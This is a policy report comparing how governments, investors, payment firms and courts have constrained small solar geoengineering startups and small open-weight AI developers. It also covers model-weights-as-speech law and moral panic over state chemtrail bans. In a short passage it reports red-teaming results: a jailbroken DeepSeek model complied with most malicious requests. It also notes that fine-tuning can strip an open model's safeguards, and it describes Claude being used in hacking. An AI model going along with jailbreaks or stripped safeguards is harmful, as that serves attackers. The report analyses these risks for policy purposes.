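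- Hosting. Lawfare has described talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Large websites would probably comply, and many casual users would never find the files elsewhere. Determined users could go to a Chinese website or copy the files directly from one another.

- Business use. Companies have offices, accounts and auditors, so most would obey. But as Amodei argued in July, attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares it to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States and raise prices there.

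- Private possession. To enforce this, police would have to search people's computers for files that can fit on a memory stick. Few democracies would accept that for a technology that most people use harmlessly.

The second option could be useful in a milder form that required large hosts to run a basic safety test before listing a model and to remove any model that failed. Making hosts liable for every model would give them good reason to delete anything doubtful, including many harmless models from small developers who couldn't afford to argue. The testing rule would have a modest cost, given the earlier estimate of about $550,000 to test every text-generation model on Hugging Face. It would apply wherever the uploader lived, and a hobbyist wouldn't need a lawyer. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly favors focusing on firms that provide access to models and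 abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims.

### Whether weights are speech

An American ban or licensing law might also face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. Export rules required permission from the State Department, which refused. According to an article in Lawfare, a district court ruled that the paper and the program's source code were both speech, and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops speech before it happens. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but later withdrew its opinion, and the government relaxed the rules before the courts settled the question.

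Lawyers disagree about whether the same reasoning covers model weights. People write source code and can read it, whereas a training run produces the weights and nobody can read them in any ordinary sense. This is a strong reason to treat weights more like a machine than a text. The opposing view, also in Lawfare, is that language models are made from expression and produce it, so they have a good claim to count as "pure speech" and receive the strictest constitutional protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional, but questions whether a chatbot's answers are messages from any person, since the developer may disagree with them.

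The first argument seems stronger for a law that tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because such a law concerns what the model can do, not any opinion. It would be weaker for a law that refused licences to models whose output expressed unwelcome political views. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the question is unsettled and that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. In other licensing cases, these protections have included a short deadline for the decision and quick court review. Both would particularly help small developers, since a startup could run out of money during a delay that would hardly affect a large company.

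A Chinese lab probably couldn't bring such a challenge itself, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations acting abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American who wanted to download the model might be able to. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law interfered with their right to receive it. Nobody knows whether judges would treat model weights the same way. Controls on chips avoid most of this difficulty, since they restrict equipment rather than publication.

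### Controls that still work after a move

A government can still influence someone who has left if that person depends on a supplier or customer who stayed behind. The table compares the main points of control in the two fields.

| Point of control | What it can stop | Whether it still works after the actor leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Launch sites | Flights from one country | No |
| Sulfur dioxide | Very large purchases | Hardly, because suppliers in many countries sell it |
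| Helium | A campaign of millions of balloons | Partly, because few countries produce much of it, but a small firm needs little and can switch to hydrogen |
| High-altitude aircraft | A programme large enough to cool the planet | Yes, because the few manufacturers depend on their own governments |
| AI chips | Large training runs | Mostly, if the countries that make the chips cooperate and limit smuggling |
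| Cloud services | Large rented jobs, and small ones if the provider knows what to look for | Yes, if the rule follows the customer and the provider obeys it |
| Model hosts | Easy public access to a file | Partly, because a host can remove a foreigner's upload, but other copies remain |
| Business users | Commercial use in one country | Yes for that country's businesses, but not for criminals |

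The controls on aircraft and chips remain most effective when an actor moves, but they affect only large projects. Mexico tried to control the launch site, which was what Make Sunsets could most easily replace. Unlike Mexico, the United States could have affected the firm in either country by banning the sale of unproven cooling credits, because the firm's investors and many of its customers were probably American.

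For small AI developers, the nearest equivalent is the model host. Someone who wants thousands of strangers to use an altered model needs a well-known website, and most would rather pass a test than publish on a site with few visitors. Cloud companies can also impose conditions when the developer rents chips. Neither control applies to a person who alters a model at home and gives it to a few friends, whichever country that person lives in.

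## What reputation and legal penalties have deterred

Even when no government controls their equipment, many small actors can lose investors, customers, a bank account or the respect of others in their field. Make Sunsets and Stardust have both faced this pressure for years, but only Stardust has tried hard to win over its critics.

Scientists condemned Make Sunsets as soon as they heard of it, but the company carried on. Miller, in *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*, describes Iseman as emboldened by the criticism and admits that another article about him probably helps. Critical coverage does not seem to help sales much. Lockley (2022), in *Make Sunsets Monthly*, shared a newsletter in which the firm said such coverage had brought 17,000 website visits and 14 small orders.

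### The EPA's 26 questions

In a letter dated 14 April 2025, Tardif (2025), a senior official in the air office of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told Iseman and Song that the agency was evaluating whether the Clean Air Act applied to them. Section 114 of that law lets the EPA demand information from anyone who operates a source of emissions or who may know something the agency needs to enforce the law. The firm had 30 days to answer. If it did not, the EPA could order it to comply and fine it. Giving false information would be a crime.

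EPA's *Information Request Questions* (2025) covered the firm's owners, staff and revenue, its suppliers, and how it filled the balloons. The agency asked for the date, place, maximum altitude and gas content of every launch, and the number of balloons that had burst on the ground. It also asked how many balloons the firm could launch in a day, which suggests it was thinking about growth. Finally, it requested permits, correspondence with officials, and details of any authority that had forbidden the launches, in the United States or abroad.

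The EPA announced the demand the next day (EPA, 2025). Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the firm showed how climate extremism had "overtaken common sense". The agency also stated that Mexico had already banned the firm, although its list of questions for the firm included whether any foreign authority had done so. The EPA later corrected the statement, according to Inside Climate News.

Iseman told the same outlet that the letter was "surprising and scary". He was more defiant in SRM360's *US Environmental Protection Agency Shines Spotlight on “Make Sunsets”*, where he called the letter political theatre and promised to keep delivering credits. He pointed to an EPA threshold of 100 tons of sulfur dioxide a year, below which emissions count as minor. At its average load, the firm would have to launch about 100,000 balloons a year to reach that. The threshold comes from rules for federal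 projects in polluted areas, so it does not exempt a private firm, but the comparison shows how little gas was involved. The climate scientist Daniele Visioni said in the same article that some American coal plants emit more than 20 tons of sulfate a day. At that rate, a plant would match everything Make Sunsets had released in about seven minutes.

The law professor Tracy Hester told SRM360 that the Clean Air Act "doesn't squarely apply" and offers no clear way to regulate the launches. The firm was already reporting to NOAA, so the government could get much of the information there. Hester also disliked the announcement's political tone, which may have weakened the pressure on the firm. The EPA was loosening rules for coal plants at the time, which made it easy for Iseman to dismiss the inquiry as a stunt.

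Green Prophet's *Make America cool again, says Make Sunsets* reports that two former EPA lawyers helped the firm reply to the agency, and that the founders predicted it would "stay out of our way". The firm launched five more balloons that month, carrying a total of about 5.9 kg of sulfur dioxide.

So far their prediction has been right. According to EPA's *Government Action*, by July 2025 the agency was reviewing whether it could use existing powers to halt the launches, especially if they grew, or whether Congress would have to pass a new law or another agency should take over. EPA described the amount released as extraordinarily low and has not published a result of the review. Its *Frequent Questions*, last updated in August 2026, mentions no action against the firm, and no fine or order is publicly known. The only federal penalty that page mentions is up to $10,000 for failing to report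 to NOAA, about what the firm spent in a week in mid-2025.

The inquiry may still have slowed Make Sunsets. The firm had launched 147 balloons by April 2025, and SRM360 later counted only a little over 160. But SRM360's count is undated, and weak sales or bad weather could explain a slower pace just as well.

### Who pays for the balloons

Investors probably had more power over Make Sunsets than the EPA did. In May 2025 the firm took in $9,414 and spent $40,135, according to Green Prophet, so customers covered less than a quarter of its costs. The rest had to come from savings, most of which investors had supplied.

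Those investors do not seem to have minded the criticism. The firm had about $659,000 in the bank at the end of 2022, just before Mexico objected, and about $969,000 in mid-2025. If it spent around $40,000 a month over those two and a half years, it must have taken in roughly $1.5 million. In June 2025 it had enough money for 20 months. Eighteen months later, Kloosterman reported it had enough for 13, so it had found more money or cut its spending. Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail and hope one or two will make a fortune, so they may tolerate a controversial firm that a bank or a university would avoid.

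Make Sunsets may also face private lawsuits. *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) reported that a conservative group called The GeoFight was preparing to sue companies that aim to reflect sunlight. Its leaders are lawyers who dispute mainstream climate science and believe that aircraft are spraying the public with toxins. Even a weak case can hurt a small defendant. If Make Sunsets spent $200,000 on lawyers, it would lose the equivalent of about five months' running costs even if it won.

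Pressure from other scientists may be weakening. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents attended a three-day meeting on climate intervention in Reykjavik. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field whose members are still divided over money, governance and deployment but much less afraid of being seen. Having hundreds of respectable people discuss the subject could make a balloon startup look less outrageous, but it could also give those people more reason to disown anyone who might embarrass them.

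### Stardust's attempt to win trust

Stardust can't ignore its critics as Make Sunsets does, because it wants governments to buy its system, and no minister will want to explain a supplier's terrible reputation. It also needs the great powers to tolerate it. Erin Sikorsky, a former American intelligence official, told E&E News that the United States and China "could stop somebody from doing this if they wanted to".

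Stardust at first dealt with this mainly through secrecy, which did not deter investors. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the company had $15 million in funding, and Stardust has since raised another $60 million. A 2023 presentation to investors described full global deployment as early as 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. Stardust says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking.

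In 2025 the company hired the law firm Holland & Knight to lobby Congress. A firm that wants to sell only to governments with adequate rules has an honest reason to ask for rules, but it also has a strong interest in what they require. Hannah Safford, a climate adviser in the Biden White House, told E&E News that it "rarely works out well" when those who develop such a technology also govern it. She was responding to the company's scientific disclosures, but her objection applies at least as well to lobbying.

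Stardust published safety principles on 2 April 2026. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) describes a 14-page paper recommending that researchers use materials that are safe for people and the environment, design systems they can scale up or down, and build precise monitoring tools. The company also expanded its own guiding principles, which it called a voluntary code of conduct. Six weeks later it posted six papers on its particles and the equipment for spreading and tracking them. University researchers helped write most of the papers. None had yet been peer reviewed, though Stardust said it was submitting them to journals.

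Shuchi Talati told E&E News that Stardust "cannot create their own principles and then applaud themselves for following them", and it cannot set its own safety standard and then certify its own compliance.

The disclosures changed Stardust's conduct in a limited way. Outside scientists can now criticise the particles in public, and several have. But the papers might have appeared in 2026 even if nobody had complained about the secrecy. Stardust was also seeking patents, which made secrecy less necessary, and Yedvab said the company had always known that governments would want solid scientific evidence. Stardust has not given any outsider the power to stop it. The company would provide much better evidence of restraint if it accepted an independent review and then dropped a profitable plan because the reviewers rejected it.

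It is also unclear whether Stardust has tested its system outdoors. In October 2025 it told reporters that tests could begin as early as April 2026, with the particles staying inside a modified aircraft about 11 miles up. There is no public record of the company releasing its reflective particles into the stratosphere, and *Chilling effect* (WJG 2026), a short newspaper item, still called the technology untested in October 2026. In July 2025 the EPA knew of only one company that had released such material in the United States, Make Sunsets, but that statement predates Stardust's planned tests, and Stardust works mainly in Israel. Stardust has probably not made an open-air release in the stratosphere, but the evidence is thin. If the company did hold back, its reputation may be part of the reason, but so may ordinary engineering delays.

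### What each kind of actor has to lose

An actor that wants government contracts is the easiest to influence, because it needs officials to trust it for years. But this mainly pressures it to look trustworthy, and the pressure depends on contracts being possible. If every government refused to deal with Stardust, its investors might sell the technology to someone less patient.

Condemnation can reward people who want attention. But they still need to reach an audience and take payments, so a website or card company may be able to stop them even when condemnation from many scientists doesn't.

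Iseman seems to want attention, but he also believes in what he is doing. He told Freethink (*The startup using balloons to cool the planet*) that when he first read about cooling the planet with particles, he kept asking, "Why has no one done this?" Objections from experts won't stop someone who thinks the experts are too timid. Yet he has mostly obeyed the law. *Startup halts geoengineering operation in Mexico* (Hiar, 2023) reported that the firm announced its pause in Mexico within a week of the environment ministry's objection. The firm files reports with NOAA and has answered the EPA, and Iseman insists that the launches are legal. A clear American ban would therefore probably have stopped him, or at least made him leave, though it would not stop a believer who was willing to go to prison.

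An anonymous actor has no reputation under a real name to protect, and a penalty matters only if someone can identify who is responsible. Neither climate firm's case shows whether reputation or penalties would deter an anonymous actor.

The same kinds of people exist in AI. Peer pressure stopped Leahy from releasing his version of GPT-2, but it did not stop Gokaslan and Cohen from releasing theirs, and that one release was enough to make the model public.

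### Payment companies and websites

Small AI developers often rely on a company that can stop serving them faster than a regulator could act. Civitai, a small firm, runs a website where people share image-generating models, and many users had fine-tuned theirs to imitate a particular person. Oxford researchers led by Will Hawkins counted nearly 35,000 such models online in 2025, with almost 15 million downloads. Nearly all imitated women, and many were meant for making sexual images. Someone with 20 photographs and a home computer could make such a model in about 15 minutes.

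In April 2025 Civitai tightened its rules under pressure from payment companies. Its card processor dropped it the following month anyway because the site would not remove all sexual content. Within days, Civitai banned AI models of real people. Civitai had venture funding from Andreessen Horowitz, but the payment companies forced the change. In July it blocked visitors from Britain, saying a small team could not afford to comply with the country's online safety law.

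Many of the models remained available after the ban. By July users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, the news site 404 Media reported. This resembled Make Sunsets' move to Nevada but was easier, because the users only had to copy files. The ban still made the models harder to find for anyone who did not already know where to look.

A company with a legal claim can also get quick results, though not always on the issue that worries the public. In January 2026 Peter Steinberger, an independent programmer, renamed his popular open-source AI agent, Clawdbot, after Anthropic complained that the name was too close to Claude. Security researchers were warning at the time that the software gave an AI model broad access to people's computers and that many users had set it up unsafely. Steinberger fixed some of the flaws but kept the software available. He changed the name within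 days because Anthropic could have taken him to court, while the researchers had no comparable power to make him act on their warnings.

### Lawsuits and regulators

A determined plaintiff can greatly change how a small AI developer operates. The large record companies sued Udio, a startup whose model generates songs, in 2024 for training on their recordings. In October 2025 Udio settled with Universal Music, agreed to build a licensed service, and stopped letting customers download the songs they made. Because Udio had kept its model's weights private, the change applied to all its customers almost at once.

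Character.AI, a chatbot startup with about 20 million users, is far bigger than most of the developers discussed here, but it also restricted its product after legal pressure. In October 2024 a mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots for months, killed himself. Other families sued, and federal regulators began asking questions. In November 2025 the company stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the cases.

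Regulators have a more mixed record with small firms. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission barred Rytr, a small company with an AI writing tool, from selling a service that generated customer reviews, because people could use it to write fake ones. A year later, under a new administration, the commission cancelled the order on the grounds that it placed too great a burden on AI. A developer who expects such a reversal has less reason to obey, or at least less reason to give up a product permanently.

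Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 because the company had not properly explained what it did with personal data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, since the order covered the company's handling of their data, not copies running on their own machines.

Anonymous operators are the hardest to reach. ClothOff is an app that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nude images. Apple and Google removed it from their app stores, and most social networks banned it, but it remained available on the web and through Telegram. When a teenager in New Jersey sued in October 2025, with help from a clinic at Yale Law School, her lawyers had trouble finding anyone to serve with the papers. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and the lawyers believed its operators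 lived in Belarus.

Lawsuits against such sites still have some effect, because operators who want paying customers can't hide completely. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 similar websites in August 2024, and by June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California.

In nearly all these cases, a victim or rights holder knew about the harm and wanted to act on it. A record company can find its songs in a training set, and a teenager can recognise her own face. If a model would help someone make a pathogen, there is no victim who could sue until the pathogen is used. The record is therefore encouraging for frequent harms to identifiable people, but not for rare disasters.

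### A fine the firm can't pay

Suppose a law sets a fine of $1 million for publishing a model without testing it, and the chance of being caught and fined is 5%. The expected cost is 5% of $1 million, or $50,000. If a firm would earn an extra $30,000 by skipping the tests, the fine should deter it.

Now suppose the firm has only $200,000. It can't lose more than that, so the expected cost to its owners is 5% of $200,000, or $10,000, and skipping the tests looks profitable. The table compares this firm with one that has $20 million.

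| Penalty | Expected cost to a firm with $20 million | Expected cost to a firm with $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a $1 million fine | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| 5% chance of a $10 million fine | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| 20% chance of a $1 million fine | $200,000 | $40,000 |

Making the fine ten times larger has no effect on the small firm, but catching offenders four times as often makes skipping the tests unprofitable on average. A legislator who wants to influence small developers should therefore fund detection before raising the maximum fine. A basic test of every uploaded model would be cheap and might do more than a penalty that deters only companies with assets.

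The calculation leaves out some things founders care about. In a bankruptcy, they would lose the company's future profits as well as its bank balance, and they might find it hard to raise money again. Criminal penalties and personal fines on founders also don't depend on what the company owns. But a two-person firm that is running out of money has little future profit to protect, and its founders may be most tempted to publish something reckless at that point.

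### Insurance

Insurance could help cover damages that a small firm can't pay. If the law required developers to buy insurance before releasing a model, and an insurer thought there was a 5% chance of a $1 million claim, it would charge at least $50,000. The developer would then pay for the expected harm in advance. The insurer would also have a reason to charge less to firms that tested their models or kept the weights private, as insurers already do for factories that install sprinklers.

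Insurers have mostly been moving away from covering AI. In late 2025 several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers worry about claims they can't estimate, and about one faulty model causing thousands of losses at once.

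Clear cases of an insurer making a small developer withhold or change a model are hard to find. Insurers and investors negotiate in private, so a few may never have become public. But no general law requires a startup to buy insurance before it uploads weights, and a startup that loses its policy can keep operating. Compulsory insurance would change that, but it would also keep out some harmless developers if insurers refused to quote them a price. A hobbyist who uploads a model under a false name would still not buy insurance.

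## Moral panic and the making of bans

Federal law allows a fine of up to $10,000 if the solar geoengineering startup Make Sunsets fails to report a launch, but its founders could go to prison for five years if it launched in Florida. Florida is one of three states that have banned solar geoengineering since 2024. Some lawmakers behind these bans seem to have worried less about startups than about a nonexistent secret programme to spray the public from aircraft. Opponents of restrictions on open-weight AI models suspect that exaggerated fear is also shaping the debate over those models.

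### Five tests for a moral panic

A moral panic is a surge of public alarm out of proportion to the evidence for the supposed threat. The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted when two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, fought in seaside towns in the 1960s. The fights were mostly minor, but newspapers exaggerated them, the public came to expect worse, and the police and courts dealt harshly with young people who had done very little. Cohen called the people blamed in such episodes folk devils.

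In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five tests:

- Concern: people worry more than before, and polls, news coverage or new bills show it.
- Hostility: they blame a particular group and treat it as an enemy.
- Consensus: the worry is common across society, or at least across a large part of it.
- Disproportion: the worry goes well beyond what the evidence supports.
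- Volatility: it appears suddenly and may fade just as fast.

Disproportion is the most important test, because a public that is worried, hostile and united may be right, but it is also the hardest to apply. In 1986 P. A. J. Waddington criticised scholars who had called Britain's fear of mugging a moral panic, arguing that they had no good way to say what a proportionate reaction would have been. Without an independent measure of the threat, the label may mean only that the writer doesn't share the fear. The label is also convenient for anyone who wants to avoid regulation. An asbestos manufacturer could once have used it against people who were right about asbestos. Cohen said the term did not imply that nothing had happened.

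A bad argument for a ban does not show that the ban is wrong. The scholars who want an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering would also forbid outdoor experiments, for reasons unrelated to secret spraying.

### Seventy bills and one new law

In the latest session, legislators in 29 American states introduced 70 bills to ban geoengineering, and one became law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*, published in August 2026. The article lists Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida as the states with bans, but does not identify the new law.

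The state measure against geoengineering that became law in 2026 is probably Louisiana's Act 601. The Louisiana Legislature's *SB189* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate by 29 votes to 2 and the House by 74 to 22, and became law on 1 June without the governor's signature. It widened a ban that Louisiana had adopted in 2025, so the number of states with bans stayed at three. The other candidate is a New Hampshire resolution against geoengineering. Citizens Count's *HR 35 (2026)* (2026) marks it as having become law, but the same page's status line shows that only the House passed it, and a one-chamber resolution expresses an opinion without binding anyone.

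Other counts cover a longer period. Hester and Segall (2026), in *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, found 133 bills in 38 states since 2023. SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026) shows 37 states by late July. Its count is one state lower even though it also includes bills that only require disclosure, probably because of a small difference in definitions or timing. On either count, about three quarters of the states have considered a bill. Only about 3% of the 133 bills have become law, if the total includes Louisiana's amendment.

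### What the laws forbid

The three bans use similar language. The table gives their main terms.

| | Tennessee (2024) | Florida (2025) | Louisiana (2025, widened in 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Releasing substances in order to affect temperature, weather or sunlight | The same, or in order to affect climate | The same as Florida, including by burning fuel in an aircraft engine |
| Penalty | A misdemeanour, with fines of up to $10,000 a day | A felony, with up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine | None in the acts themselves |
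| Cloud seeding | Forbidden | Forbidden, and the old licensing system repealed | Forbidden, and the old licensing system repealed |

This report takes the wording of Tennessee's ban from SRM360 (2025) and the penalty from OpenSkies, an anonymous tracker that supports the bans. In Florida, aircraft operators face a lower maximum fine of $5,000, according to the Florida Senate's summary, but the same prison term.

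All three laws apply according to the purpose of a release, so they cover Make Sunsets but not airlines. They forbid releases but not sales, so a Floridian can apparently still buy a cooling credit for a balloon launched in Nevada.

It is less clear whether the bans cover research. Computer modelling and most laboratory work release nothing into the atmosphere. A team that releases a kilogram of chalk dust to see how it spreads could argue that the ban doesn't apply, because the team doesn't intend to cool anything. But few university lawyers would want to test that argument when the penalty is prison. This uncertainty may be why Poulin classes Florida's law as a ban on implementation, while the Federation of American Scientists describes all three laws as bans on research as well. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 46* (2025) makes exceptions for firefighting, farming and forestry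 below 1,000 feet, but not for scientific research.

Some of the failed bills went much further. The South Dakota Legislature's *House Bill 1294* (2026) would have made it a felony to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere on a large scale to counteract climate change. That could have covered a big tree-planting project. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2656* would have let a state department call on the National Guard to enforce a ban that included cloud seeding.

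Cloud seeding usually means releasing silver iodide into clouds to produce more rain or snow, and western states have used it for decades. Hester and Segall report that nine states were spending or planning to spend at least $20 million on it in 2024, and that five states with proposed bans have programmes of their own. Farmers and water agencies therefore had a reason to oppose the broadest bills. In February, Wyoming's House rejected a ban by 38 votes to 24 while approval for cloud seeding moved forward (Wyoming Public Media, 2026). Idaho passed a law setting authorisation and reporting rules for cloud seeding. Scientists who want to study solar geoengineering outdoors are a much smaller group than farmers and water agencies, and no state's water supply depends on their work.

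### How the spraying theory reached the legislatures

Jet exhaust contains water vapour, which freezes into a white trail when the air is cold enough. The trail may vanish quickly or last for hours, depending on how moist the air is. Believers in a conspiracy theory that began in the 1990s call the trails "chemtrails" and think they are chemicals that somebody is spraying on purpose. Gizmodo cites a 2016 survey in which leading atmospheric scientists rejected the idea of a secret spraying programme. Hester and Segall estimate that about 10% of Americans believe in one.

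Louisiana's debate shows the theory's influence most clearly. The word "chemtrails" does not appear in the 2025 bill, but lawmakers used it in debate, according to Axios' *Louisiana among at least 12 states seeking "chemtrail" ban* (2025). When a colleague asked Representative Kimberly Landry Coates which chemicals she had evidence of, Coates named barium and said there were others with names too long to pronounce. The 2026 amendment moved the law closer to the theory by adding aircraft fuel. But it kept the purpose test, so it forbids only flights on which someone burns fuel to change the weather or climate.

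Serrano's *States Are Moving to Ban Weather Modification, Enshrining Conspiracy Into Law* quotes a 2024 Tennessee law, which says it is "documented" that the federal government may conduct geoengineering experiments by dispersing chemicals.

Organised groups spread the bills from state to state. Hester and Segall found that anti-vaccination organisations had coordinated efforts to pass bans and linked them to conspiracy theories about Covid. The Make America Healthy Again movement, which is close to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., also supported many of the bills. Hiar reports that The GeoFight, the group that plans to sue sunlight-reflecting startups, began in February 2026 and asks hundreds of thousands of followers for money.

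It is harder to say how much private launches contributed. The theory is about 30 years old, but the wave of bills began in 2023, soon after the public learned about the balloons in Mexico. But the White House also published a plan for solar geoengineering research that year, and the pandemic had left behind large networks of people who distrusted health officials.

Supporters did use the launches. At an Idaho hearing in March 2026, the sponsor of a measure against solar geoengineering pointed to Mexico's response to unauthorised experiments (geolawwatch, 2026, *Idaho HJM018*). The radio station KPCW (2026) mentioned Make Sunsets and the cancelled experiment in Alameda in its coverage of a Utah bill. Senator Ileana Garcia, who sponsored Florida's ban, complained of "a lot of unauthorized activity" that nobody regulated (quoted in The Daily Climate).

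Make Sunsets probably made the bills easier to defend by giving supporters a real example of someone acting without consent. But it doesn't seem to have been the main cause, since the debates focused on aircraft and metals, and the firm uses balloons and sulfur dioxide. Solar geoengineering is also rare in the federal database. A co-presenter told the Idaho hearing that government auditors had found only 4 cases among 1,084 weather modification reports. However, the database is a poor guide to actual activity, because the auditors estimated that 78% of initial reports contained at least one error.

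### Supporters' own reasons

Many supporters gave reasons that don't depend on secret spraying being real. Garcia said Florida had to take responsibility for its own airspace because there were no federal guidelines, according to Local 10's *Florida Senate passes weather manipulation bill* (2025). The claim about federal guidelines is largely true of solar geoengineering, since federal law requires people to report it but not to get permission.

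Opponents repeatedly objected to the lack of consent. KSL's *Utah lawmakers shoot down bill targeting 'chemtrails'* quotes Senator Ron Winterton, who sponsored Utah's bill, telling a committee that Utahns were probably "the experimental lab rats". Winterton didn't specify which chemicals he thought people were spraying, and the committee rejected the bill four to two. But anyone who lives downwind of a balloon could make the same complaint about consent without believing in chemtrails. A witness in Idaho objected to companies profiting from experiments that residents hadn't agreed to, and Mexico's government and the Saami Council made similar objections.

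Air quality was another concern. Witnesses in Idaho blamed metals in soil and snow for dying bees, infertility and Parkinson's disease, without showing that anyone had sprayed the metals. One lawyer reasonably pointed out that jet engines emit very small particles, which people who live near busy airports breathe more of, but also claimed without support that metallic particles form persistent trails in the stratosphere. None of the three bans would reduce ordinary jet pollution, because airlines don't produce it in order to change the weather.

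### How well the bans fit the tests

The number of bills is clear evidence of concern, and there is clear evidence of hostility too. Blaze Media's *'We're not playing that game'* (2025) described the targets of Florida's bill as climate alarmists with "shadowy and potentially deadly schemes", and several bills would have sent offenders to prison.

Only a minority of people believe the spraying is happening, and nearly all the bills to ban it failed. But in the states that passed bans, the votes weren't close. Florida's bill passed the Senate 28 to 9 and the House 82 to 28. Legislators who don't believe the theory may still see little reason to oppose a ban on something nobody is doing, especially when constituents care about it.

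The volatility expected of a moral panic does not fit this case well, because the theory has lasted for three decades, legislators have kept introducing bills for four years, and more states considered them in 2026 than in the first months of 2025.

Whether the bans are disproportionate depends on which fear they are measured against. They are plainly disproportionate as a response to secret spraying. Against large-scale solar geoengineering, a state ban is a weak measure, since particles released elsewhere would still arrive. Five years in prison for releasing a balloon with less than a kilogram of sulfur dioxide looks excessive given the physical effects, although a legislator might defend a severe penalty as a way to stop the practice before it grows. The bans therefore come partly from a moral panic about aircraft, but also from other worries that people can hold without panicking.

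### The alarm over Chinese open models

The 2026 calls to restrict open-weight AI were mainly about Chinese models. According to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026), a White House memorandum of 23 April alleged that foreign organisations, mostly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. In June Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign against it so far. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent justified the threat of sanctions by calling distillation theft.

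Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, compared the arguments to those for banning TikTok, and thought they combined claims about national security with propaganda about China. He doubted that Moonshot could have distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, because Fable 5 had been available only briefly and was offline for part of that time. His argument about timing is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out distillation from an older model. He also argued that distillation is learning rather than theft, but that is partly a legal question and has little to do with whether K3 is dangerous.

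The debate combined several different claims, and some have much better evidence than others.

| Claim | Evidence | Type of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models have weaker safeguards | Federal tests of DeepSeek's models in 2025 | Safety |
| Chinese labs distilled American models | Allegations by the White House and Anthropic | Mainly commercial |
| An open model could help someone make a pathogen | Tests of closed models, and the short lag before open ones catch up | Safety, partly speculative |
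| The world will come to depend on Chinese software | The popularity of Chinese open models | National rivalry |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the federal tests. When it used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The results are real evidence, but the government also used them in a trade contest, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presenting them as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The difference matters less for a determined attacker, who can fine-tune away the safeguards of an open model from either country.

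Documented harm from open models has mostly involved images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found offenders using open image generators on their own computers to make child abuse material. The thousands of models that imitate real women are another example. Neither problem was central to the July dispute, which was about language models, chips and China. One of the best-documented cases of hacking with a language model involved a closed model, Claude, which Anthropic reported in November 2025 had been used against about 30 organisations by hackers it linked to the Chinese state. But reported cases probably make closed models look worse by comparison, because Anthropic could see what its customers were doing and nobody sees what people do with a downloaded model.

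Concern about AI in general is widespread. In a 2025 Pew survey, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and 10% said they were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that year, 80% wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Neither result shows what people think about open weights, and polls on that subject are scarce.

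People who follow the issue clearly lack consensus, since more than 270 organisations signed the July letter against restrictions. Chinese labs have faced hostility, though some of it is ordinary competition. The alarm fits the volatility test better than the geoengineering bans do, because it has risen sharply after impressive Chinese releases. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing Chinese AI technology. The bill, which critics warned could make downloading R1 a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, made no progress.

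It is much harder to judge whether the fear of open models is disproportionate than whether the fear of chemtrails is. If there were a one in 1,000 chance each year that someone would use an open model to cause a disaster, three years without one would still be 99.7% likely. If the chance were one in a million, three such years would be almost certain. The record so far is therefore too short to distinguish between these risks, even though one is a thousand times larger. By contrast, secretly spraying the whole country would need aircraft, chemicals and thousands of workers, so decades without a credible leak or a contaminated fuel supply count heavily against it. Nobody can be confident enough about rare disasters to call the fear of open models a moral panic, but citing those disasters doesn't justify a restriction whose real aim is to protect American companies from competition.

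### What the restrictions hit

Hester and Segall found no documented violations of Florida's ban, and report that the state's environment department had received no applications for weather modification in 68 years. The burden fell on airports. The attorney general told all 125 public-use airports to report aircraft equipped for weather modification, according to AIN's *Florida Bans Weather Modding and Geoengineering Aircraft at Public Airports* (2025). Publicly owned airports must report every month or lose state funding. If all 125 did so, the state would receive 1,500 reports a year.

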